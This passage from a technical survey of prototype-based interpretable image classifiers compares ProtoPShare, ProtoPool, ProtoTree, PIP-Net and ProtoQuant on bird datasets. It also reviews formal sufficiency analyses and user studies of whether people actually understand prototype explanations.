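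### Prototypes with named concepts

Another approach attaches words to prototypes during training. It starts from the concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named features, such as "blond hair", and then uses only those features to make its final prediction. The names are easy to read, but nothing guarantees that the network's "blond hair" output responds to blond hair.

Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, connect each name to pictures. Their model makes a prediction in four steps:

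1. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts, such as the hair and the nose, and blacks out everything else.
2. The model compares each part with all the prototypes and turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1.
3. Each prototype has a probability for every concept. The model averages these probabilities using the shares and rounds the result to yes or no.
4. A final network predicts the class from these answers.

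Suppose a patch of hair has a share of 0.7 for a prototype whose probability of "blond" is 0.95, and a share of 0.3 for one whose probability is 0.10. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695, so the model predicts "blond".

A table shows users each prototype's picture beside its concepts. Halfway through training, the procedure replaces every prototype with a real image part. The model then computes the prototype's numbers from that picture alone, so they cannot contain information from elsewhere in the photograph. The blacked-out background gives a similar guarantee for the new image, but ProtoPNet's boxes do not. A person may still be unable to see the information the model uses, because compression traces inside the part would remain.

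The table can help people find and correct wrong labels. Colamonaco and colleagues trained the model on coloured handwritten digits after relabelling 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s. Some of the resulting prototypes showed one digit but carried the label of another. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

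The evidence from birds is weaker. On CUB, the model predicted the species correctly 63.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. But Colamonaco and colleagues treated each photograph as a single part and gave the model a pretrained network's output instead of the image, so the experiment does not test whether the concepts correspond to visible parts of a bird.

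The named concepts describe a prototype but don't explain why an image part matched it, because the match still depends on similarity in latent space. One prototype for faces has the labels "bangs", "blond hair" and "wavy hair". A brown-haired person with bangs might match it because of the bangs, and the model could also predict "blond hair". Training on concept labels discourages such matches, but the table would not show which feature had caused one.

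## Combining prototypes into a decision

Fully explaining one ProtoPNet prediction on CUB takes 200 scoring sheets, with 2,000 rows in total. Elhadri and colleagues note that many of the prototypes are redundant, because every species has its own set. A yellow breast, for example, may separate one group of species from another without being unique to any one species. Later networks share prototypes between species, arrange the prototypes in a tree, or remove most of the weights.

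### Merging prototypes after training

ProtoPNet has an optional pruning step that deletes prototypes if they resemble other species too closely. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, found that it could delete at most 30% of the prototypes, and that about 30% of the deleted ones showed real parts of the object instead of background. Their own method merges prototypes:

1. Train an ordinary ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes.
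2. Measure how similar every pair of prototypes is.
3. In each of the most similar pairs (the top 5%, for instance), delete one prototype. Its species now uses the other one, which takes over the deleted prototype's weights.
4. Adjust the last layer, then repeat from step 2 until few enough prototypes remain.

The distance between two vectors is a poor guide in step 2, because the separation cost pushes the prototypes of different species apart even when they show the same thing. Rymarczyk and colleagues instead compare how two prototypes, p and q, behave on the training photographs:

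similarity of p and q = 1 / Σ (score of p − score of q)²

The sum runs over all training photographs, and each score is the prototype's best match in that photograph. Suppose there are three photographs, on which p scores 3.9, 0.5 and 2.0 and q scores 3.7, 0.6 and 2.1. The squared differences add up to 0.06, so the similarity is 16.7. A prototype that scored 1.0, 3.0 and 2.0 would have a similarity of only 0.07 to p.

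In one network, this procedure merged 18 prototypes from 17 species into a single prototype of a belly lighter than the wings. The researchers also asked 57 people to compare pairs of prototypes that each measure ranked as most alike. People found the pair from the new measure more consistent in 195 of 285 answers, and the pair with the closest vectors more consistent in 61.

With a ResNet-34 backbone, merging down to 400 prototypes gave an accuracy of 74.7%. A ProtoPNet trained with 400 prototypes from the start reached 72.6%, so it helps to learn many prototypes and then merge them. But a ProtoPNet that kept 1,655 prototypes reached 79.5%, so merging lowered accuracy by almost five points.

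Merging prototypes also changes what the explanation shows. If Lincoln's sparrow and Henslow's sparrow share a prototype of an eye, its picture comes from only one of them, and the score for the other species rises when the bird in the image resembles that picture of its relative. If the prototype has the same weight for both species, it adds equally to both scores and doesn't affect which is higher.

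### A shared pool

ProtoPool learns which species share which prototypes during training, so it doesn't need to merge prototypes afterwards. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, give the network a pool of 202 prototypes for CUB and give each species ten slots. At the start of training, every prototype has an equal share of each slot, about 0.005. By the end, one prototype in each slot has a share close to 1.

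The difficulty is that gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, while choosing one prototype out of 202 is all or nothing. ProtoPool uses a formula called Gumbel-softmax, which turns a slot's learned preferences, q, into shares:

share of prototype i = exp((qᵢ + ηᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp((qₘ + ηₘ)/τ)

The η terms are random noise, which makes the network try different prototypes. The temperature, τ, controls how strongly the choice concentrates on one prototype. Without the noise, preferences of 1.0 and 0.5 between two prototypes give shares of 62% and 38% when τ is 1, but 99.3% and 0.7% when τ is 0.1. A further loss term penalizes assigning the same prototype to two slots of the same species.

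In ProtoPool, Rymarczyk and colleagues also change the similarity score. Their focal similarity is the highest value in a prototype's similarity map minus the map's average. A prototype that matches striped wings with a peak of 6.10 and an average of 0.52 scores 5.58. One that matches the whole photograph equally well scores zero, so training favours prototypes of distinctive parts over patches of sky. The change barely affected accuracy, but 40 people rated the salience of the highlighted features 3.66 out of 5 with it and 2.85 without it.

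Replacing Gumbel-softmax with ordinary softmax had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 85.5% to 80.3% on birds and from 88.9% to 64.5% on cars. Ordinary softmax can leave a slot as a blend of several prototypes, and replacing that blend with a single prototype at the end probably loses information.

Accuracy levelled off at around 200 prototypes and ten slots per species. The reader has a tenth as many pictures to learn, though each species' score can still use ten prototypes. Sharing prototypes also shortens some comparisons between species. Prothonotary and Wilson's warblers share four prototypes of yellow feathers, so a reader asking why the network chose one over the other can concentrate on the prototypes they don't share.

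### A tree of prototype tests

ProtoTree is a decision tree whose tests use prototypes instead of columns. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) presents it as a way to break the reasoning into small steps. Each branching point (node) holds one prototype and tests whether the photograph contains a part that resembles it. Each leaf holds a probability for every species.

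A strict yes-or-no test would give gradient descent nothing to work with, since a tiny change to a prototype usually leaves the answer the same. During training, every photograph therefore goes down both branches at once. The similarity, a number between 0 and 1, is the share that takes the "present" branch. Suppose the tree first tests for a red throat and, if it finds one, for a hooked beak. A photograph with similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 reaches the three leaves in these proportions:

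| Leaf | Share of the photograph | Leaf's probability for species X | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red throat and hooked beak | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.126 |
| Red throat, no hooked beak | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.648 |
| No red throat | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Total | | | 0.774 |

The total changes smoothly with both similarities, so gradient descent can adjust the prototypes and the leaves. After training, the tree can follow just the more likely branch at each node. This photograph would end at the middle leaf, and the explanation would be "red throat, no hooked beak".

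The ProtoTree for CUB has 202 prototypes. If the tree were perfectly balanced, each path would pass through seven or eight of them, far fewer comparisons than any scoring sheet needs. With a ResNet-50 backbone trained on iNaturalist, ProtoTree reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for a ProtoPool of the same size. Averaging five ProtoTrees raised accuracy to 87.2%, but a reader would then have to follow five paths.

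Rymarczyk and colleagues object that a tree can reach a conclusion only from what is absent. It might predict a sparrow because the photograph shows no red feathers, long beak or wide wings, though the same is true of many other species. The last of Rudin's arrest rules also rests only on absences, and it is easy to follow. But a database reliably records whether someone has three prior offences, while a photograph may not show a bird's beak because the bird is facing away from the camera.

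When a tree follows a single path, later matches also can't make up for a bad one. One wrong branch near the top can rule out the correct leaf, whereas a bad match on a scoring sheet loses a few points that other matches can make up. This may be why ProtoTree lost the most accuracy of the four networks in Sacha and colleagues' test.

*Neural Prototype Trees* calls ProtoTree fully simulatable, but as with ProtoPNet, this is true only once the similarity scores are known. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce a case in which ProtoTree gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to parts that may not look alike to a person.

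### Sparse scoring sheets that can abstain

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) also scores each species with a weighted sum of prototypes, but sets most of the weights to zero. Its main aim is to prevent one prototype from standing for several different things in the real world, so it trains the prototypes before using any species labels. The network receives two altered copies of each photograph and learns to assign the same prototype to the same spot in both. This is self-supervised learning, in which the training signal comes from the images alone.

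A prototype in PIP-Net is one position in the latent patch. With a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, each patch has 768 numbers, so there are 768 prototypes. Softmax turns the numbers in each patch into shares that add up to 1, and max pooling keeps each prototype's highest share in the photograph. The last layer's weights are never negative, and training pushes most of them to zero.

Suppose the cardinal class has a weight of 4 for a crest, 3 for a red breast, and zero for everything else. A photograph with shares of 0.9 and 0.8 for these parts gives the cardinal 6.0 points, while a photograph of a teapot with shares of 0.01 and 0.02 gives it 0.1. Elhadri and colleagues note that PIP-Net can abstain if every species scores that low. ProtoPNet can't, because its softmax turns even 200 poor totals into probabilities that add up to 1. Abstention does not catch every unfamiliar input, because a species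 missing from the training data may also have a crest and a red breast.

One measure of whether prototypes have a consistent meaning is purity, the fraction of a prototype's image patches that overlap the same labelled part of a bird. *ProtoQuant* reports these values for CUB test photographs:

| Network | Purity |
|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.46 |
| ProtoPShare | 0.43 |
| ProtoPool | 0.36 |
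| ProtoTree | 0.14 |

PIP-Net's lead depends partly on its finer grid of 28 by 28 cells. When ProtoQuant gave PIP-Net a 7 by 7 grid and froze most of its backbone, PIP-Net's purity fell to 0.34. The networks that share prototypes between species scored below ProtoPNet, perhaps because a shared prototype has to match more varied parts.

ProtoQuant itself, from 2026, combines a head like PIP-Net's with a backbone that never changes. It first learns a codebook, a fixed list of vectors that stand for the latent patches the backbone tends to produce. Each patch, z, goes to the code, c, with the highest cosine similarity, and training moves the codes to reduce

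codebook loss = average of |z − c|²

Each code moves towards the average of the patches assigned to it and then serves as a prototype. In each cell, a softmax over the similarities means that a higher value for one code lowers the values for the others. Max pooling keeps each code's highest value across the cells, and each species' total is a sum of these values with non-negative weights. Because the backbone stays fixed, a pass through the training data takes about half as long.

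*ProtoQuant* describes its prototypes as grounded in the training data. This link is weaker than the one projection provides, because an average of patches generally doesn't equal any of those patches.

With its full codebook and a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, ProtoQuant reached 87.8% accuracy on CUB, compared with 88.4% for the ordinary network. When the researchers kept only the ten codes with the highest weights for each species, accuracy fell to 67.2%. Fine-tuning the pruned network raised it to 86.1%. The frozen network's high accuracy therefore depended on many small contributions that a short explanation would leave out. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, ProtoQuant scored 77.9%, three points below the ordinary network.

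### The designs side by side

The table compares the networks on CUB. The first five rows come from Rymarczyk and colleagues, and the accuracies in the last two come from *ProtoQuant*. Only rows with the same backbone are directly comparable.

| Network | Backbone | Prototypes in total | Comparisons that count for one species | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, pruned | ResNet-34 | 1,655 | About 8 | 79.5 |
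| ProtoPShare | ResNet-34 | 400 | Up to 10 | 74.7 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-34 | 202 | Up to 10 | 80.3 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-50 (iNaturalist) | 202 | Up to 10 | 85.5 |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50 (iNaturalist) | 202 | 7 or 8 per path, if balanced | 82.2 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 768 | Varies by species | 84.3 |
| ProtoQuant, pruned and fine-tuned | ConvNeXt-Tiny | At most 2,000 | 10 | 86.1 |

ProtoPool shows that a network can have 90% fewer prototypes without losing accuracy, but nobody has a general method for finding the right number. Elhadri and colleagues point out that a very small set is easier to read, while a larger one leaves more room for prototypes with a clear meaning.

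### How many scores settle a prediction

ProtoPNet's explanations usually show only the few highest similarity scores. The prediction also depends on the other scores, so the network could assign a different species to a second photograph with the same top scores. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) examines how many scores an explanation must list to rule this out. An abductive explanation is a set of facts about an input that guarantees the same prediction for every input that shares them. It is latent if the facts concern similarity scores instead of pixels.

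The simplest version lists scores from the highest down. An unlisted score must be at least 0 and at most the lowest score on the list. For each rival species, the program sets every unlisted score to the value within those limits that most favors the rival. If the predicted species still beats every rival, the list is sufficient. Otherwise, the program adds the next score and repeats the check.

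Suppose that a network has three prototypes and two species:

| Prototype | Similarity score | Weight for clay-coloured sparrow | Weight for Brewer's sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow's head | 4.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Brewer's sparrow's head | 3.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Brewer's sparrow's wing | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The clay-coloured sparrow wins by 4.0 points to 3.5. If an explanation lists only the top two scores, which are both for heads, the wing's score could be anywhere from 0 to 3.0. At 3.0, the Brewer's sparrow would have 6.0 points and win, so the top two scores don't settle the prediction. The third score settles it by showing that the wing hardly matched. An explanation that lists only good matches would leave this out. If the first score had been 7.0, the top two would have been enough, because the Brewer's sparrow could have had at most 6.0.

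The problem is worse in a full-sized network, where many tiny weights can add up. Suppose 1,900 unlisted prototypes could each score up to 2, and each had a weight only 0.005 higher for the rival than for the predicted species. Together they could close a gap of 19 points.

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets. On CUB, a sufficient list had 239 scores on average, with 217 for correct predictions and 352 for wrong ones. On Stanford Cars, the averages for correct and wrong predictions were 12 and 141. A long list could therefore be a sign to users that a prediction is doubtful, although a small gap between the two highest totals might be an equally good sign and take less computation.

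They conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations, which list about ten prototypes, are misleading. The averages do not prove this. With an average of 12 prototypes for correct predictions on cars, many individual lists could be shorter than ten. The method also allows any combination of scores within the limits, including ones that no photograph could produce, so a smaller set might be enough for real photographs. Even so, the average on birds is 239, far above ten, and the ten highest scores clearly fail to guarantee many of those predictions.

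Geometry can rule out some impossible combinations. If a patch is at distance 0.1 from a sparrow prototype, and that prototype is at distance 1 from a woodpecker prototype, the patch must be between 0.9 and 1.1 from the woodpecker prototype. With ε at 0.0001, its similarity score for the woodpecker is between 0.60 and 0.80, so the explanation doesn't need to list it. But this reasoning applies to one patch at a time, so the explanation has to list pairs of patches and prototypes. There are 98,000 such pairs for CUB, and explanations needed 671 of them on average for correct predictions and all of them for wrong ones.

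Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extend the method to networks that measure similarity in other ways. These are the average lengths of a sufficient list of top scores on CUB:

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Scores needed | Share of all prototypes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9 | 314 | 16 |
| ProtoPNet with bell-shaped prototypes | 81.4 | 95 | 5 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5 | 67 | 31 |
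| TesNet | 86.8 | 58 | 3 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7 | 18 | 2 |

PIP-Net does well because no score can exceed 1 and most weights are zero, so the unlisted prototypes can do little to change the result. The number of scores it needed had a standard deviation of 38, about twice the average, so most photographs probably need fewer than 18 scores and a few need many more. The advantage is smaller on other data, such as photographs of 102 kinds of flower, where PIP-Net's shortest explanations averaged 103 prototypes and ProtoPNet's averaged 199. ProtoPNet's figure for CUB also rose from 239 to 314 between the two papers at almost the same accuracy, so the results depend on the training run as well as the design.

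A single path through a ProtoTree is a sufficient explanation by construction, although the comparison does not include ProtoTree. Every photograph with the same results at the nodes on that path reaches the same leaf, whatever its scores on the other prototypes. In a balanced tree with 202 prototypes, seven or eight results would therefore guarantee the prediction.

### What a weighted sum cannot express

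Apart from ProtoTree, all these networks compute a species' total in roughly the same way:

total = Σ (weight of prototype × its best match anywhere in the photograph)

Because only the best match counts, the formula gives two white wing bars the same score as one, unless both fall within a single patch and the prototype shows a pair. In ProtoPool, a second match lowers the score slightly, because it raises the average that focal similarity subtracts. If one cell in a map of 49 scores 6 and the rest score 0, the focal score is 5.88. If two cells score 6, it is 5.76.

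The sum also ignores position. Shuffling the 49 latent patches of a photograph would leave every total unchanged, so the sum cannot require the head to be above the tail or the eye stripe to be next to the beak. Some of this information may still reach the scores, since each patch also depends on its surroundings, but the scoring sheet wouldn't show it. The movable pieces in Deformable ProtoPNet and ProtoViT tie nearby parts together, but only within one prototype. The network still adds up the prototypes regardless of where they matched.

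The sum also cannot represent parts made of smaller parts. An eye, a beak and a crown belong to a head, but the scoring sheet would list all four as unrelated rows, and the eye's points could not depend on whether a head matched around it. Rymarczyk and colleagues mention networks with hierarchies of prototypes, but those hierarchies follow a taxonomy of classes, such as species within a family, rather than the structure of a body.

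Each of these cases needs a rule in which one match changes the meaning of another, and addition does not allow that. Suppose that species A has either a black cap or a striped breast but never both, while species B has both or neither. If each feature simply adds a fixed amount to A's lead over B, then

lead (cap only) + lead (stripes only) = lead (both) + lead (neither)

A correct classifier would need both leads on the left to be positive and both on the right to be negative, which is impossible. A network could avoid this problem if the backbone had already combined the two features within one patch, but then the reader would not see the combination. A tree can represent the rule explicitly by testing for the cap and then testing for stripes on each branch. It cannot count matches or compare their positions any better than a scoring sheet can, because each of its nodes also uses only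 the best match anywhere in the photograph.

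## Tests of whether people understand the explanations

A scoring sheet can describe a network's arithmetic correctly and still be useless to its reader. Some studies of explanations measure whether people like them or find them clear, while others test whether people can predict the network's decision or notice when it is wrong. Success on one of these measures does not imply success on another. For example, an explanation that makes the network's answer obvious may look just as convincing when the answer is wrong.

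### HIVE's two tasks

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two methods that produce heat maps. GradCAM is a post hoc method that highlights the regions behind an ordinary network's prediction. BagNet is an inherently interpretable network that scores small regions separately and adds up the scores. The comparison involved 19 studies, each with 50 different people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. In the studies that covered all four methods, participants saw CUB photographs without species names, so they had to rely on the explanations instead of knowledge of birds.

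In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. The table shows how often they thought it was right.

| Method | Correct predictions believed (%) | Incorrect predictions believed (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 |
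| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 |

Kim and colleagues attribute these results to confirmation bias, because people tended to believe predictions that came with explanations, even wrong ones. The evidence for this is weaker for ProtoPNet than for GradCAM. Participants varied so much that ProtoPNet's 53.6% has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is indistinguishable from chance. ProtoPNet also has the largest difference in the table, so its explanations gave people some information about whether a prediction was right. No group saw predictions without explanations, so people may have trusted the computer regardless of what it showed them.

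In the distinction task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and tried to pick the correct one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the network had classified the photograph correctly, participants were right 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree.

GradCAM's lead does not mean that it helps people catch errors. Kim and colleagues also asked GradCAM's participants which class they thought the network had predicted. For photographs that the network had misclassified, people identified its prediction 53.6% of the time but the correct species only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The heat maps apparently helped people see which class the network favoured, whether or not that class was correct. Kim and colleagues did not run the distinction task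 on misclassified photographs for the two prototype networks, so ProtoPNet's 54.5% does not show whether its explanations help people catch errors either.

### Where ProtoTree's readers went wrong

ProtoTree's poor result does not seem to come from its tree structure. The tree in this study had 511 nodes and up to ten steps, which overwhelmed people in pilot tests. Kim and colleagues therefore showed participants the network's path up to the last two nodes and let them decide whether each of those nodes' prototypes was present. The two yes-or-no answers lead to one of four species. If the answers were independent and equally likely to be right, a success rate of 33.8% means that people were right about 58% of the time at each node.

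Participants understood decision trees, correctly answering 86.5% of questions about a simple example. They had more trouble judging whether part of a photograph matched a prototype. Their similarity ratings barely correlated with ProtoTree's scores (0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement). Hoffmann and colleagues had used deliberate attacks and file compression to make a network's judgements differ from people's, but this study found a mismatch with ordinary photographs.

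The evidence on ProtoPNet's similarity scores is less clear. Kim and colleagues compared rankings and found correlations of −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, where negative values mean agreement. Neither was statistically significant (p = 0.49 and 0.12), but these p-values imply that each correlation was based on only ten data points, too few to detect moderate agreement reliably.

People still valued the explanations. On average, they rated their own understanding between "fair" and "good", and slightly lower after seeing their results. They also said they would prefer a network without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. Asking people only whether they want explanations would not show how little these explanations helped them.

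### A second study, with the scores shown

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to several features of this design:

- It hid the similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by class, although the network uses the scores to combine evidence from all its prototypes.
- It asked for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, and people may disagree about what each point on the scale means.
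- It assumed that every prototype has a meaning, although some show only background.
- It marked prototypes with rectangles, which can include parts of the bird that the heat map does not highlight.
- It covered only two prototype networks and one dataset for them.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified the explanations. A full ProtoPNet explanation includes ten prototypes with their source images, heat maps, scores and weights, but participants saw mainly the matched image parts. This limits what the study can show about the complete scoring sheet. Hiding the scores also has an advantage, because people who can see which class has the highest scores don't need to understand the pictures.

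Davoodi and colleagues tested six prototype networks on birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and related animals. They outlined the highlighted areas instead of drawing rectangles, and admitted only people who had passed a practice test. They replaced the ratings with three simpler tasks:

1. People saw two prototypes and chose the one that marked a relevant, identifying part of the object and nothing else. They could also choose both or neither.
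2. People saw two matches, each consisting of a prototype and the image region it matched, and chose the one whose parts were conceptually more alike. Again, they could choose both or neither.
3. People saw a photograph's ten highest-scoring prototypes, with their relative scores and a number for each class, and guessed which class the network had chosen.

The table shows how often people accepted the prototypes and matches, and how often they guessed the network's decision. SPARROW is a version of ProtoPNet that trains its prototypes to be more distinct. The third task did not suit ProtoTree, because ProtoTree does not add up scores.

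| Network | Prototypes accepted (%) | Matches accepted (%) | Decisions guessed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | Not tested |

People accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but fewer than half of its matches. So even with simpler questions and better outlines, what people see as similar differs from what the network scores as similar. Davoodi and colleagues explain that to classify an image correctly, a network only needs a patch to be closer to the right class's prototype than to any other, even if the two don't look alike. They trained a TesNet with just one prototype for each of seven groups of animals, and it was about 88% accurate even though the matched regions looked little like the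 prototypes.

ProtoPNet's 96.0% is less impressive than it seems because participants could answer without looking at the pictures. Each prototype came with the number of its class, so if seven of the ten prototypes were numbered 41, a participant could simply answer "41". Counting was harder with ProtoPool, whose prototypes belong to several classes and each came with three numbers. In Ma and colleagues' survey, people shown ProtoPNet's explanations did little better than chance at choosing between a network's two most likely species. That was a harder choice, but the result suggests that people cannot generally predict ProtoPNet's decisions as well as the 96.0% implies.

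The third task also left out difficult cases. Davoodi and colleagues kept only photographs for which the network would make the same decision using its top ten prototypes alone. Most of ProtoPNet's decisions on birds passed this test, but only 12% of ProtoPool's did, and only 39% did with 100 of its 202 prototypes. Soria and colleagues needed far more scores because they let the other prototypes' scores vary, whereas Davoodi and colleagues removed those prototypes.

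### Recognisable prototypes and useful ones

A prototype can show a clear part of an object without helping anyone identify the class. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 15 people and ten ImageNet classes that required no expert knowledge. Participants first saw the prototypes for a class and guessed which of the ten it was. They were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree. After learning the class, they judged whether each prototype was useful for identifying it. Only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's counted as fully useful.

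ProtoPNet's two results are compatible because people need only one recognisable prototype to guess the class. One of its snowmobile prototypes shows the whole vehicle, so people can guess the class even though other prototypes show background. ProtoTree shares prototypes between classes, and those near the top of a path may have little to do with the class at the end. On the path to "snowmobile", most of the prototypes suggested an aeroplane, and only the last one showed snow.

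This also helps explain why people in Davoodi and colleagues' study accepted 89.6% of ProtoTree's prototypes. They judged whether a prototype showed an identifying part of the object in its own source image. That object could belong to a different class from the one at the end of the path.

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also used computer-generated pictures of simple solid shapes to test whether the complexity of photographs caused prototype collapse, in which a class's prototypes show similar content. In one set, each class had two shapes that no other class shared. Ideally, ProtoPNet's two prototypes for a class would have shown one shape each, but both showed similar content, so collapse can occur even with very simple images. A reader who treats a class's prototypes as a description of the class may therefore miss some of its most obvious features.

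### Scores that a program can compute

Studies with people take time to design, so researchers often use automatic scores instead. Three common ones measure purity, consistency and stability.

| Score | What it measures | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | How often a prototype's closest image patches show the same labelled part | The closest patches are typical of everything the prototype matches |
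| Consistency | How reliably the highlighted region covers the same labelled parts across many images | The highlighted region is the one that the network used |
| Stability | How little a match changes after small alterations to the image | These alterations should not affect the match |

Purity and consistency also depend on the labelled parts being the right concepts. CUB marks 15 points on each bird, such as the beak. A prototype that matched yellow feathers anywhere on the body would score poorly, although people might understand it immediately. One that always matched the head would score well even if it was responding to traces of file compression there. A prototype can also be perfectly stable without meaning anything to people.

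Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between people's confidence in a prediction and three automatic scores of how well GradCAM's heat maps located the object. None of these scores measures understanding directly. They were designed for heat maps, but the result is a reason to check automatic scores for prototypes against people's judgements too.

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, calculated 22 measures, 13 of them new to this field, for ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, each with a ResNet-50 backbone and a 7 by 7 grid. To test stability, they slightly changed each photograph's brightness, contrast and colours, and added noise, blur and light compression, all at once. They then recorded how far the best match moved and how much its score and rank changed. PIP-Net was the most stable overall, which is unsurprising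 because it is trained on altered copies of photographs.

To measure consistency, they used PRP, which traces a score back to the pixels. They drew a box around the most relevant 5% of pixels and recorded which labelled parts of the bird fell inside. All three networks had low consistency scores, though PIP-Net's was slightly higher. A prototype often seemed to have a clear meaning in one photograph but covered different parts of the bird across the test set.

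PIP-Net did much worse on this measure than on purity in its original paper. Schlinge and colleagues note that the original purity score uses only a prototype's ten closest training images, which are likely to be its clearest examples. The coarser grid may also explain part of the gap, as it may in *ProtoQuant*'s comparison.

Another measure counts the prototypes that score at least a tenth of the highest similarity score in a photograph. On CUB, the averages were 1,348 of 2,000 prototypes for ProtoPNet, 168 of 205 for ProtoPool and 68 of 858 for PIP-Net. An explanation that shows five or ten prototypes therefore leaves out most of the active ones in every network. The counts differ partly because the networks calculate similarity with different formulas. If ProtoPNet's best match scores 4, a patch whose squared distance from its prototype is about a hundred times larger still passes the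 threshold. PIP-Net uses a softmax, which makes most scores close to zero.

Schlinge and colleagues conclude that PIP-Net is the most interpretable of the three. It was also the most accurate on all four datasets, with 74.0% on CUB against 70.2% for ProtoPNet and 67.3% for ProtoPool. But these accuracies are roughly 5 to 10 points below those in the original papers, so better training might change the comparison. On two collections of animal photographs, PIP-Net's prototypes focused more on the background. The study had no human participants, so its conclusion is about properties that should make a network easier to understand.

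### User studies from 2025 and 2026

PIP-Net also did fairly well in a test with people. Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) compared it with CFM and with their own network, DisParQ. DisParQ assigns each location in an image to exactly one of 1,024 prototypes and uses at most 16 prototypes per image. It learns the prototypes without class labels, from the output of a large pretrained network. CFM finds visual concepts and names them using a fixed vocabulary.

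For each prototype, 120 participants rated how consistently it captured the same part of an object. They then saw a new image and picked which of four regions matched the prototype. They were right 69% of the time with DisParQ, 60% with PIP-Net and 53% with CFM, compared with 25% for guessing. They also rated DisParQ's prototypes the most consistent.

Asking people to pick a region in a new image tests understanding better than asking them for ratings, because they have to apply what they think the prototype means. People can often learn what a prototype means, though even with the best method they were wrong in about three cases out of ten. Pardyl and colleagues were testing their own network, and the task did not require participants to predict a classification or judge whether it was right.

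Other recent studies mostly collected opinions about prototypes:

- *Tell me why* (2025) checked 50 randomly chosen images for each prototype that had contributed to predictions. One prototype showed a bird's breast in every image, and another showed a human in 82%. Random selection avoids purity's reliance on the closest matches.
- *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) asked people to identify inconsistent prototypes and sort their image patches into two groups. It then asked whether the two resulting prototypes were more consistent than the original.
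- *ProDG* (2026), which generates prototype images to explain existing networks, asked people to rate how closely the images resembled the input. In a harder task, people chose between an explanation built from the network's highest-scoring classes and one built from random classes.

### Noticing errors

*EPIC* (2025), a post hoc method that explains existing networks with prototypes, comes closer to testing whether people notice errors. Participants judged whether a prediction was right and said how confident they were. The paper analyses the answers for right and wrong predictions separately, and reports that participants generally recognised right predictions more often than chance. This is weak evidence that they understood the explanations, because someone who believed every prediction would recognise all the right ones. The agreement task in HIVE shows why performance on wrong predictions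 matters more.

A control group without explanations would also show how much the explanations contribute. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) included one in a study of a simulated racing car, with 25 people in each group. It reports that prototypes helped people anticipate the car's failures without making them more confident overall. The result is encouraging, but predicting when a car will fail is a different task from noticing that a model has misidentified a bird.

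Software can sometimes use the prototypes to raise a warning without relying on a person's judgement. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on 150 bird species and used the distance to the nearest prototype to detect unfamiliar images. The distance distinguished pictures of house numbers from familiar birds well (AUROC 95.8%), but worked much less well for 50 bird species the network had never seen (69.1%), which share many parts with the familiar ones.

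People may find it easier to spot a fault in the network as a whole than an error in one prediction. *Tell me why* checked prototypes for consistency and found one that responded to text in the photographs, such as signatures. A person could see that this was a potential problem without knowing the bird's species. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* asked crowd workers to remove prototypes that clearly focused on misleading patches in the training images. Such faults are easy to find only if they are visible, and Hoffmann and colleagues' compression shortcut was not.

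## Correcting prototype models, and their use in medicine

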